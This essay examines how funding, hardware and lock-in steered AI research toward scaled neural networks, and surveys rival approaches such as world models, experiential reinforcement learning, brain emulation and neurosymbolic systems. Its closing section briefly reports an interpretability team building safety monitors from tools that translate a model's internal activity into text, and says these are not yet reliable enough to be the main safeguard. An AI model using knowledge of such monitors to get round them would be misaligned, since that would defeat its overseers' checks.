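On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The jury never considered whether the founders had betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

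Both sides had a lot of money at stake. Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, testified that his shares were worth about $7 billion, and Musk owned a competitor that would have gained if the court had broken OpenAI up. But they hardly disagreed that OpenAI needed capital. Musk himself had called for billions a year in his emails. They disputed who should control the company and profit from it, and a charity's need for money doesn't settle whether its founders may own shares in the company it becomes.

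The charity's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the 2025 valuation, nearly a thousand times what donors had given. But the charity gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI built AGI.

### Did the money choose the method?

By July 2017, Sutskever was convinced that AGI would need enormous computers. This was almost two years before OpenAI could sell shares, and before researchers had measured how steadily language models improve with scale. The founders therefore looked for investors because they had already chosen to rely on large computers, not because investors had pushed them to. They had also planned for some secrecy without pressure from shareholders, since Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to AGI.

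But corporate money had helped convince him. His evidence included a Google experiment that used 100 times the usual compute and a Facebook paper on training a network with 256 GPUs. He attributed Google Brain's impressive results to its having at least ten times as many GPUs as anyone else. Companies could afford to test whether more hardware helped, and nobody was running tests that large on methods companies weren't interested in.

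OpenAI also needed billions because it wanted to keep up with Google. Sutskever's July email listed having the best AI results every year as a requirement, and Musk judged OpenAI by whether it was relevant compared with DeepMind. A charity with $135 million could have paid for a lot of research on smaller models. The founders would have said this was useless if Google built AGI first, so their case for raising capital depended on their fear of losing to Google.

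### Other ways to pay for the same research

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, so it had a rich owner before OpenAI existed, but it still had to compete for computers inside Google. According to Sutskever's email, DeepMind rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, and Brain's experiments apparently used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind. Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, so it could sell shares without first converting a charity.

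| Lab | Who has formal control | What investors can earn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2015–2019 | The charity's board | Nothing |
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | The charity's board | Up to a fixed multiple of their stake |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | The charity, which appoints the company's directors | No fixed limit |
| DeepMind, since 2014 | Google, later its parent Alphabet | No fixed limit, through Alphabet's shares |
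| Anthropic | A trust that can elect most directors, and founders with 50.1% of votes on most other matters | No fixed limit |

In November 2023, OpenAI's board found its formal control hard to use. The board, which then included Sutskever, dismissed Altman after Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees in a new subsidiary, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Reuters reports that the remaining directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever had voted to reinstate him. The dispute was about Altman's honesty rather than OpenAI's finances, but the charity's directors could not easily insist on their decision when their largest investor could offer the staff jobs and computers.

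## Why has most of the money gone to one method?

Sutskever relied on a handful of experiments and his own judgement when he told OpenAI's founders in 2017 that AGI would need enormous computers. Less than three years later, OpenAI's researchers had a curve that showed how much better a language model would get with a given amount of compute. The curve made scaled neural networks unusually easy to finance. Chips, software and trained staff then made them cheaper to work on than any other method.

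### A forecast that investors could use

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. They used a score called the loss. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average the results. A lower loss means better predictions. As long as the model was large enough and had enough data, the loss L fell with training compute C according to a power law, in which C₀ is a constant:

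L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11% (a factor of 10^−0.05, or 0.89). A loss of 3 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5%. After the cut, the loss is 2.67 and the probability is about 7%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

These returns were poor but very steady. The trend held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million, and the network's proportions made little difference. A lab could therefore train cheap models, fit a line to the results and estimate how well an expensive one would do.

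But the first recipe for spending the compute was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised labs with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model and text should each grow about 3.2 times. They argued that the earlier team had underestimated how well short training runs could work, partly because it used the same training schedule for every model. To test their recipe, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute, and also beat a model with 530 billion parameters. Relying on the same forecast, several labs had already made the expensive mistake of training very large models on only about 300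 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor, in which N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Spending more money shrinks only the other two terms. Researchers also don't know why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), so they have no theory that predicts when the trend might stop.

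It is easier to raise money for research with predictable results than for untested ideas. Suppose an executive has $100 million. She can train a bigger model that will almost certainly bring in $120 million, or fund ten untested ideas at $10 million each. Each idea has a 5% chance of bringing in $300 million. Together, the ideas would bring in $150 million on average, but there is a 60% chance that all ten fail. A venture fund might take those odds. An executive who has to explain losses to a board would probably choose the bigger model, and so would a lender. Sutskever said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies love scaling because it is a "very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas a research manager can only tell people to go and come up with something.

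The power law predicts loss but not sales. Altman tried to link the two in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and that companies can apparently spend any amount and get predictable gains. On its own, this rule would discourage investors. If one step up in intelligence costs $1 billion, the next costs $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion, so each step has to be worth ten times as much as the last to earn the same return. Altman thinks the value rises even faster, but he gives no measurements. His claim is a judgement he made while raising money, whereas the scaling laws are based on hundreds of trained models. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat in the autumn of 2026 despite the release of GPT-6.2.

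### What changed with reasoning models

From 2024, labs put much more compute into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good attempts at tasks. They also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Progress sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many tests grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before.

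The returns became harder to forecast, though. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, called the practice "more art than science". They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a rule and found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off at a ceiling. They could accurately predict the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half. But the ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A lab can't make up for a bad recipe by buying more chips, and some recipes that look better in small tests do worse in large ones.

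The forecasts are also less reliable for some skills than for others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the forecasts' accuracy depended on the training data and the type of test. They trained two models on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the two new ways to spend compute. Using data from OpenAI's models, he estimated that 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning brings the same gain as 100 times as much for answering. He expects labs to rely increasingly on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone asks a question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little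 data on reinforcement learning. If Ord is right, labs will need even more data centres, but customers will pay for more of the compute as they use it.

### Chips and software that suit one method

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. For decades, neural networks were held back because they suited neither. Researchers had invented most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. The popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were designed for logic and suited symbolic AI.

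GPUs changed this, although manufacturers built them for video games, which, like neural networks, need many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Chip companies now design chips specifically for neural networks. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so a company needs to be confident that customers will still want it several years later. Researchers with unusual ideas have to make do with chips meant for something else. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to track how an object's parts fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about the transformer,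 the network design in most current language models. Chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text that might prove better in the long run.

The history supports both sides of the argument about money. AI investors didn't pay for the first GPUs, so neural networks got their start without the sums they now attract. Symbolic AI lost its lead despite having the programming languages, the students and even some specialised machines. But to overtake it, neural networks needed GPUs, which another industry happened to have developed, and a rival today would have to compete with chips built specifically for neural networks. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

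### How a small lead can become permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) how a technology can win through luck and then become impossible to dislodge. In his model, people choose in turn between two technologies, each of which gets more useful as more people adopt it. A technology is worth a + rn to the next person, where a is how well it suits that person, n is the number of earlier adopters, and r is how much value each of them adds.

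Suppose research labs choose between methods A and B, one at a time and in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A lab gets 10 points of benefit from the method it naturally prefers and 5 from the other. Each lab that uses a method also makes it more useful to later labs, by writing software, training staff and finding mistakes. This adds 2 points per earlier user for A and 2.5 for B.

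| Lab | Natural preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7.5 | A |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7.5 | A |
| 5 | A | 16 | 7.5 | A |
| 6 | B | 13 | 12.5 | A |
| 7 | B | 15 | 12.5 | A |

Lab 6 prefers B but chooses A, because A already has four users. From then on every lab chooses A and A's lead keeps growing, which is called lock-in. Although every lab chose sensibly, they ended up with the worse method. The 101st lab gets 203 or 208 points from A, depending on its preference, but it would get at least 255 if the first 100 had all chosen B.

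The result depended on which labs chose first. If labs 3 and 4 had preferred B, then lab 5 would have chosen B despite preferring A, and B would have won. Subsidies can also be smaller if they come early. A subsidy of 1 point would have kept lab 6 on B, while the 101st lab would need more than 190.

In Arthur's model, labs can't wait, can't predict what others will do, and choose between technologies that nobody owns. Real AI companies own much of their technology and try to predict the market. This may make lock-in more likely, since *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) finds that expectations about later adopters can strengthen it. But the 1983 paper shows that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of adoption level off. Much therefore depends on whether each new engineer who learns about neural networks still makes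 them much more useful to everyone else after thousands have already learned.

A FindLaw article on path dependence applies a stricter test, under which lock-in is a problem only if people know of a better alternative and could switch to it without high costs. Nobody has shown that this is true of scaled neural networks. But people can hardly know that an alternative is better if nobody has paid to develop it. Arthur faced the same difficulty when he cited engineering studies suggesting that steam cars might have matched petrol ones, because no industry has spent a century improving steam cars.

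### Falling costs and uncoordinated choices

*Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay from the OECD (a policy organisation of mostly rich countries), describes two economic processes that could make AI research less varied.

One reason is economies of scale and scope. Economies of scale make each unit cheaper as a company produces more, and economies of scope make it cheaper to produce several products together than separately. A general model that costs $1 billion to train and serves 20 products costs $50 million per product. A specialised program using another method might do one of those jobs better, but a company would struggle to justify it if it cost $100 million. The OECD essay also counts benefits like those in Arthur's model, where data, skills and computers built for one technology make it more attractive to the next user.

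The other is a collective-choice problem, in which people each make sensible decisions but would do better if they coordinated. A doctoral student who picks an unpopular method will have few colleagues and little ready-made software, and reviewers may compare her results with those of a system that cost millions. If 500 researchers switched together, they could build the software and train each other, but none of them gains by going first. Companies face a similar problem. A firm that spends years making a neglected method work may find that competitors copy it, so it keeps little of the value. Competition over publications, products and test scores also increases the pressure for quick results, which are easier to get from the dominant method.

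The OECD essay concedes that concentrating on one method may be efficient, because it saves researchers from spending years on dead ends. It recommends variety partly to spread risk, as an investor does by holding more than one share.

### Data centres already built and staff already trained

Suppose a data centre for neural networks costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years and costs $3 billion a year to run. A data centre for a rival method costs the same to build, lasts as long and produces equally good results, but costs only $2 billion a year to run. Ignoring interest, a company starting from nothing would pay $5 billion a year for neural networks and $4 billion for the rival. But a company that has already built the first data centre can't get its $10 billion back. It would pay $3 billion a year to carry on and $4 billion to switch, so it is right to stay with neural networks.

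On these figures, the company should switch when its equipment wears out. But large companies buy new equipment every year, so it never all needs replacing at once. They also have a reason to fund research that makes their existing data centres more valuable. This explains why companies keep using GPUs better than it explains why they keep funding one kind of model, since a new method that relies on multiplying large tables of numbers could use the same data centres.

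Switching methods can be hard for researchers. Someone who has spent ten years learning to train large networks would be a beginner in symbolic AI or brain emulation, and probably a less well paid one. Sutskever told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", and that there are now more companies than ideas. In 2017 he had told Musk that a lack of fast computers was holding discovery back. By 2025 he thought a lab needed some compute to test a new idea, but not the most in the world. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people only came to trust the transformer after testing it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever also has a stake in the argument, because his new company has raised $3 billion,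 less than its rivals, to try something different.

### The case that the method earned the money

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of compute have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Compute hardly gets cheaper during a single research project, so researchers improve their programs by adding what they know about the problem. This helps at first but later holds the programs back, because the added knowledge makes it harder for them to benefit from cheaper compute.

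His examples count strongly against the idea that funding decides which method wins, because in each case established researchers had put their effort into the approach that lost. In chess, most researchers were trying to use human understanding of the game, and many were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, after researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search. In a speech recognition competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical programs that did far more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

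Sutton's lesson, however, is about search and learning in general, not language models in particular. He wants machines that can make discoveries as people do, rather than machines that contain what people have already discovered. Someone could accept the lesson and still think that training on human text is the wrong way to apply it.

The results of 2025 and 2026 greatly strengthen the case for the current method. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. That November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimization. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 software developers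 whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled it, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts when choosing experiments in AI research.

Investors' enthusiasm doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, so results like these show that the method works, though not how well another method would have done with the same money. The winning systems also use techniques from older traditions, so some of the method's apparent victory over the others comes from absorbing them. AlphaGo combined neural networks with conventional search, and one of the two optimization proofs was verified in Lean, a proof checker that works by explicit logical rules.

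### What evidence would settle it?

AlexNet and the transformer both succeeded on hardware that a university could afford, before companies were spending billions. This is good evidence that neural networks first got ahead on merit, but much weaker evidence that merit explains the size of their lead today, because no rival method has had comparable resources since.

A fairer test would give competing methods the same compute and compare how quickly they improve. Suppose method X starts with a loss of 4, which falls by 5% with every tenfold increase in compute, while method Y's loss starts at 4.5 and falls by 11%. X is still ahead after one tenfold increase, at 3.80 against about 4.01. After two, Y has overtaken it, at 3.56 against 3.61. If the three rounds of training cost $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, a research grant could pay for them. Kaplan and colleagues did something like this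 when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network.

Extending the test beyond neural networks is harder because the methods have different aims. Researchers couldn't plot a cognitive model such as ACT-R or a brain emulation on the same graph, because neither has a loss on ordinary text. Researchers would first need to agree on tasks that matter to both sides, such as learning a new game from a few examples, and count the cost of human labour as well as compute.

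If rival methods stopped improving in such tests even with good software and suitable chips, it would be reasonable to conclude that neural networks had won on merit. If a rival improved faster in small tests but still couldn't raise money for a large one, that would be strong evidence of lock-in.

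## What happens to the other approaches?

Famous researchers can now raise large sums for rival methods. In March and April 2026, two start-ups less than a year old raised over $1 billion each to pursue human-level intelligence without depending on ever larger language models. A third reportedly raised $5 billion in July. People who map brains, or who use AI to explain the mind, rely on much smaller grants and donations.

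### AMI Labs and world models

Yann LeCun helped invent modern neural networks and spent about 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist before leaving in late 2025. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he says he considers large language models a dead end. His Paris start-up, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, as well as Singapore's state investor, Temasek, according to EDB, the country's economic development agency. *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) puts the company's value at $3.5 billion before the new money, so the investors got about 23% of the company.

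AMI Labs wants to build world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment and how an action would change it. It argues that networks which generate their predictions in full work very well for text but badly for video, because so much of what a camera records is unpredictable. For example, a network that predicts every pixel of a street scene must predict how each leaf will move, even though a driver only needs to know where the cars will be.

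LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, avoids predicting pixels. An encoder E turns an image x into a list of numbers, called a representation, and does the same for a later image y. A predictor P takes the first representation and an action a, and guesses the second. Training reduces the gap between the guess and the real thing:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can leave out the leaves, since the system never has to redraw them. But if the encoder produced the same numbers for every image, the error would be zero even though the network had learned nothing, so researchers have to add a rule that keeps the representations different from each other. To plan, the system predicts the results of many sequences of actions and picks the one that should end closest to the goal.

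By mid-November 2026, the automated forecasting service FutureSearch had found no product, model or benchmark result from AMI, and the company doesn't expect to have anything to sell for about five years. Researchers connected with AMI have published a good deal, but they have mostly used tests they devised themselves. One of their models, with 109 million parameters, beat a 72-billion-parameter language model on a measure devised for the purpose. *H-JEPA* (2026), which trains world models with several levels for planning from images, compares them only with single-level JEPAs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported what JEPA tries to learn but found current models brittle. FutureSearch gives AMI a 15% chance of publicly beating a frontier language model on a recognised test before 2028.

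The frontier models are also getting better at the tasks AMI hoped they would fail. TMTPost's *世界模型变天了* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time in a simulation of a two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Anthropic says this beats most systems built specifically to control robots. Although the result comes only from a simulation, it counts against the idea that a model trained largely on text can't handle physical tasks.

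Large companies are building world models too. Nvidia's GR00T 2 predicts future images and a robot's actions together, and learned mainly from 403,000 hours of first-person video. On 50 tasks it had never practised, it succeeded 40% of the time, rising to 95% after five demonstrations of each task. If world models turn out to matter, the big companies may add them to what they already have. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models and language models complementary.

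### Ineffable Intelligence and learning from experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed round ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion.

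Frontier labs already use reinforcement learning, but they start from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data can't take a system far beyond what people already know, so future systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their best precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and became better than any human by playing against itself.

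The evidence for Silver's approach still comes mostly from games, including the founders' earlier work on StarCraft II. Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, led *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), in which a program worked out its own learning rule that outperformed human-designed ones on Atari games. A company or a hospital doesn't offer the exact rules, clear winner, or millions of daily practice games that a computer can get from a board game.

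Some of Ineffable's money comes from two public investors, the UK's Sovereign AI Fund and the state-owned British Business Bank, according to *Sovereign AI Fund Backs Ineffable Intelligence* (Jenkins-Smalley, 2026). *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company rents Nvidia chips from Google, a competitor. Sutton has founded his own company, Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. That is roughly what a human brain uses, and if it worked, the AI would be much cheaper to run and owning the biggest data centre would be much less of an advantage.

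### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), plans to build a safe superintelligence without selling anything first. He thinks current models excel at the tasks they trained on but generalise badly when the setting changes, and he wants a way of learning closer to the brain's. He has not said publicly how it works.

Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026 after getting a rare look at its research. The companies did not disclose the amount, but 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, puts it at $5 billion. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) lists earlier rounds of $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, which would bring the total to $8 billion, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. SSI had no product at the time of the deal, though גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, reported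 in August that one was close and that it would address models' limited memory and adapt to each user in real time.

SSI says its deal with Nvidia will let it multiply its compute by ten within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Sutskever is the best-known critic of relying on scale, but he says SSI now has research worth scaling and expects to need a great deal of compute for it. The deal also helps Nvidia, because SSI had mostly used Google's chips and, as 余 points out, will now move to Nvidia's. Nvidia has backed AMI as well, and it stands to benefit whichever method wins, as long as the winner needs its chips.

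### How different are the alternatives?

AMI, Ineffable and SSI have raised $9–10 billion between them, about what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spend on capital projects in five days. That is still far more than neural networks had when they first overtook rival approaches, and it went to companies with almost no results. This is evidence against a strict version of lock-in, in which nobody will pay for a rival approach. Some investors want variety for its own sake. In Fortune (2026), Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures, which funds several world-model companies, predicts many kinds of model rather than "one large, dense model to rule them all".

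But all three companies train neural networks on the same kinds of chip as everyone else, and their founders became known for mainstream work. A lesser-known researcher with a more unusual idea would learn little about her own chances from their success.

Category totals also overstate how much new research is under way. World-model companies raised more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *世界是个什么模型？*, and about 100 Chinese companies say they work on such models. But a partner at a leading venture fund thought that at most three to five start-ups were training one from scratch. One investor described firms that had changed only the name of the field in their pitch, while keeping the same team, technology and customers. In the West, Dotson (2026), in *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*, and Dina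 (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, describe more large rounds. It is often unclear what the money is for. Begeek (2026), in *World models*, found that even some partners and suppliers didn't know what these companies planned to sell, and suspects the companies keep quiet so that rivals can't copy them.

### Copying a brain

Public agencies and philanthropists pay for most brain mapping. The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, spent about $100 million on a project to map one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The results, published in 2025, cover about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections, and include recordings of many of those neurons made while the mouse watched videos. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health committed $150 million over five years to improving mapping methods. The European Union's Human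 Brain Project had a much larger budget but spent it on many other things as well.

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues, in their 2025 report on brain emulation, estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm in the 1980s and around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion of a human would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron.

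Much of the cost is human labour. Software traces the neurons through the images, but it sometimes joins two neurons or cuts one in half, and people have to find the mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) estimates this work at about 33 person-years for the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons. At the same rate, a mouse brain would take 17,000 person-years, and mouse neurons are longer and harder to follow. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to reduce the work by giving each neuron a chemical "barcode", so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell.

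A wiring map alone doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Researchers have had the roundworm's map since 1986 and still can't reproduce all of the worm's behaviour. Modelling the fly has gone better than many expected. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in the map the same simple electrical rules. When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and make the fly extend its mouthparts.

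Brain emulation is hard to finance privately. A lab that trains a mediocre language model can still sell it and put the money towards the next one, but a partial emulation of a mouse brain has no obvious customers. The field might therefore stay small even if investors thought emulation would eventually work.

### Rules and networks together

Symbolic AI has done better combined with neural networks than competing against them. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that uses both. A rule-based program derives everything it can from the facts in a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the rule-based program tries again. On 30 olympiad problems, GPT-4 alone solved none, the rule-based program alone solved 14, and the combined system solved 25.

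Investors most like combining neural networks with symbolic methods where a computer can check the answer. Harmonic, which trains models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, raised $120 million in November 2025. Symbolica, which set out in 2024 to replace much of the usual trial and error with more structured mathematics, had raised $33 million. The large labs routinely give their language models calculators, code and proof checkers, so a good deal of spending on symbolic methods is now hidden in the budgets of companies known for neural networks.

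### AI as a science of the mind

Some cognitive scientists think the engineers' success has damaged cognitive science. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that AI once helped psychologists state theories precisely and work out what followed from them. They say the aim of building a human-like machine has displaced this use, and that people now mistake systems that imitate human behaviour for explanations of it. They also offer a proof that learning from data cannot produce such a machine in any realistic amount of time.

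The proof gives the engineer every advantage. It treats human behaviour as a probability distribution over pairs of situations and behaviours, and lets the engineer draw as many error-free examples as time allows and use any learning method at all. The resulting program A must not exceed a given size. It passes if it produces a behaviour a person might show slightly more often than guessing would:

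Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| ÷ |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B(s) is the set of human-like behaviours in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε is a small margin. If two out of ten possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 20% of the time, and the program has to do a little better.

Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a problem already known to be hard. Someone supplies examples labelled yes or no, and promises that either a small program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which is true. Suppose an engineer had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. She could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist. Her method would therefore solve the hard problem quickly, and with it a huge family of problems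 (called NP) that almost all computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the step that connects the two problems. The examples in the hard problem can follow any pattern, including ones designed to be impossible to find. Human behaviour follows particular patterns, and the proof doesn't show that these are among the hard ones, so they may be learnable even if the general problem is intractable. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and consider that real learning systems favour some patterns over others.

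The objection seems decisive against the proof. If it worked for human behaviour, it would work just as well for photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", which neural networks learned to tell apart years ago. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody has described the structure that makes human behaviour learnable. But then whether it can be learned is an open question that experiments can address, rather than something mathematics has ruled out.

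Their complaint about explanation doesn't depend on the proof. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 10 million choices by 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised theories did in nearly every case. But its 70 billion parameters are hard to interpret, so its accurate predictions don't necessarily explain why people choose as they do. Still, the project shows psychologists benefiting from industry's money. They started from a model that Meta had released with open weights, and the extra training took about five days on one chip.

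### Is AGI a good goal?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal rather than to the method of pursuing it. People who say they are working towards AGI often mean different things by it, so they appear to agree when they don't. Calling the goal "general" also lets them put off saying what a system is for, and therefore how to tell whether it is any good.

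Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call another of their objections the "goal lottery", after Hooker's hardware lottery. A goal can win because of money, circumstances or luck rather than scientific or social merit. OpenAI and Microsoft's reported profit threshold for AGI is a fairly pure example, since it suited a contract and had nothing to do with how minds work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, pursue several at once and involve more disciplines in choosing them.

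Supporters of AGI as a goal can argue that its vagueness has been productive. Labs that aimed at one general system ended up with tools for programming, mathematics and office work, and it isn't obvious that separate projects would have produced them sooner. Specific goals go through a lottery too, because armies, drug companies and medical charities also fund what they happen to want. But this argument supports general-purpose models more than it supports AGI as a target, since a lab could build the same models while saying exactly which tasks they should do and how reliably.

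### What researchers expected from scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* and asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds worked in universities and 19% in corporate research. 76% thought success unlikely or very unlikely, yet most money was going to scaling.

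The models have since done much more than that result would suggest. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply, and AI has solved major open problems in mathematics. Anyone who answered "unlikely" because they expected progress to stall soon was wrong.

It is harder to say whether the 76% were wrong about AGI. A system that fails more than half of a set of freelance projects can't yet do most intellectual work. Respondents also may not have counted the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning and long reasoning as "current approaches". The respondents volunteered, and academics who can't afford to train large models have some reason to hope that scale isn't enough. The survey is now more useful as a record of what academics thought in early 2025 than as a guide to what scaling can do.

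### Eighteen months

Short time horizons also determine which projects continue inside a well-funded lab. Anthropic's interpretability team studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. For years it hoped to explain neural networks completely. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would concentrate on safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text were working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

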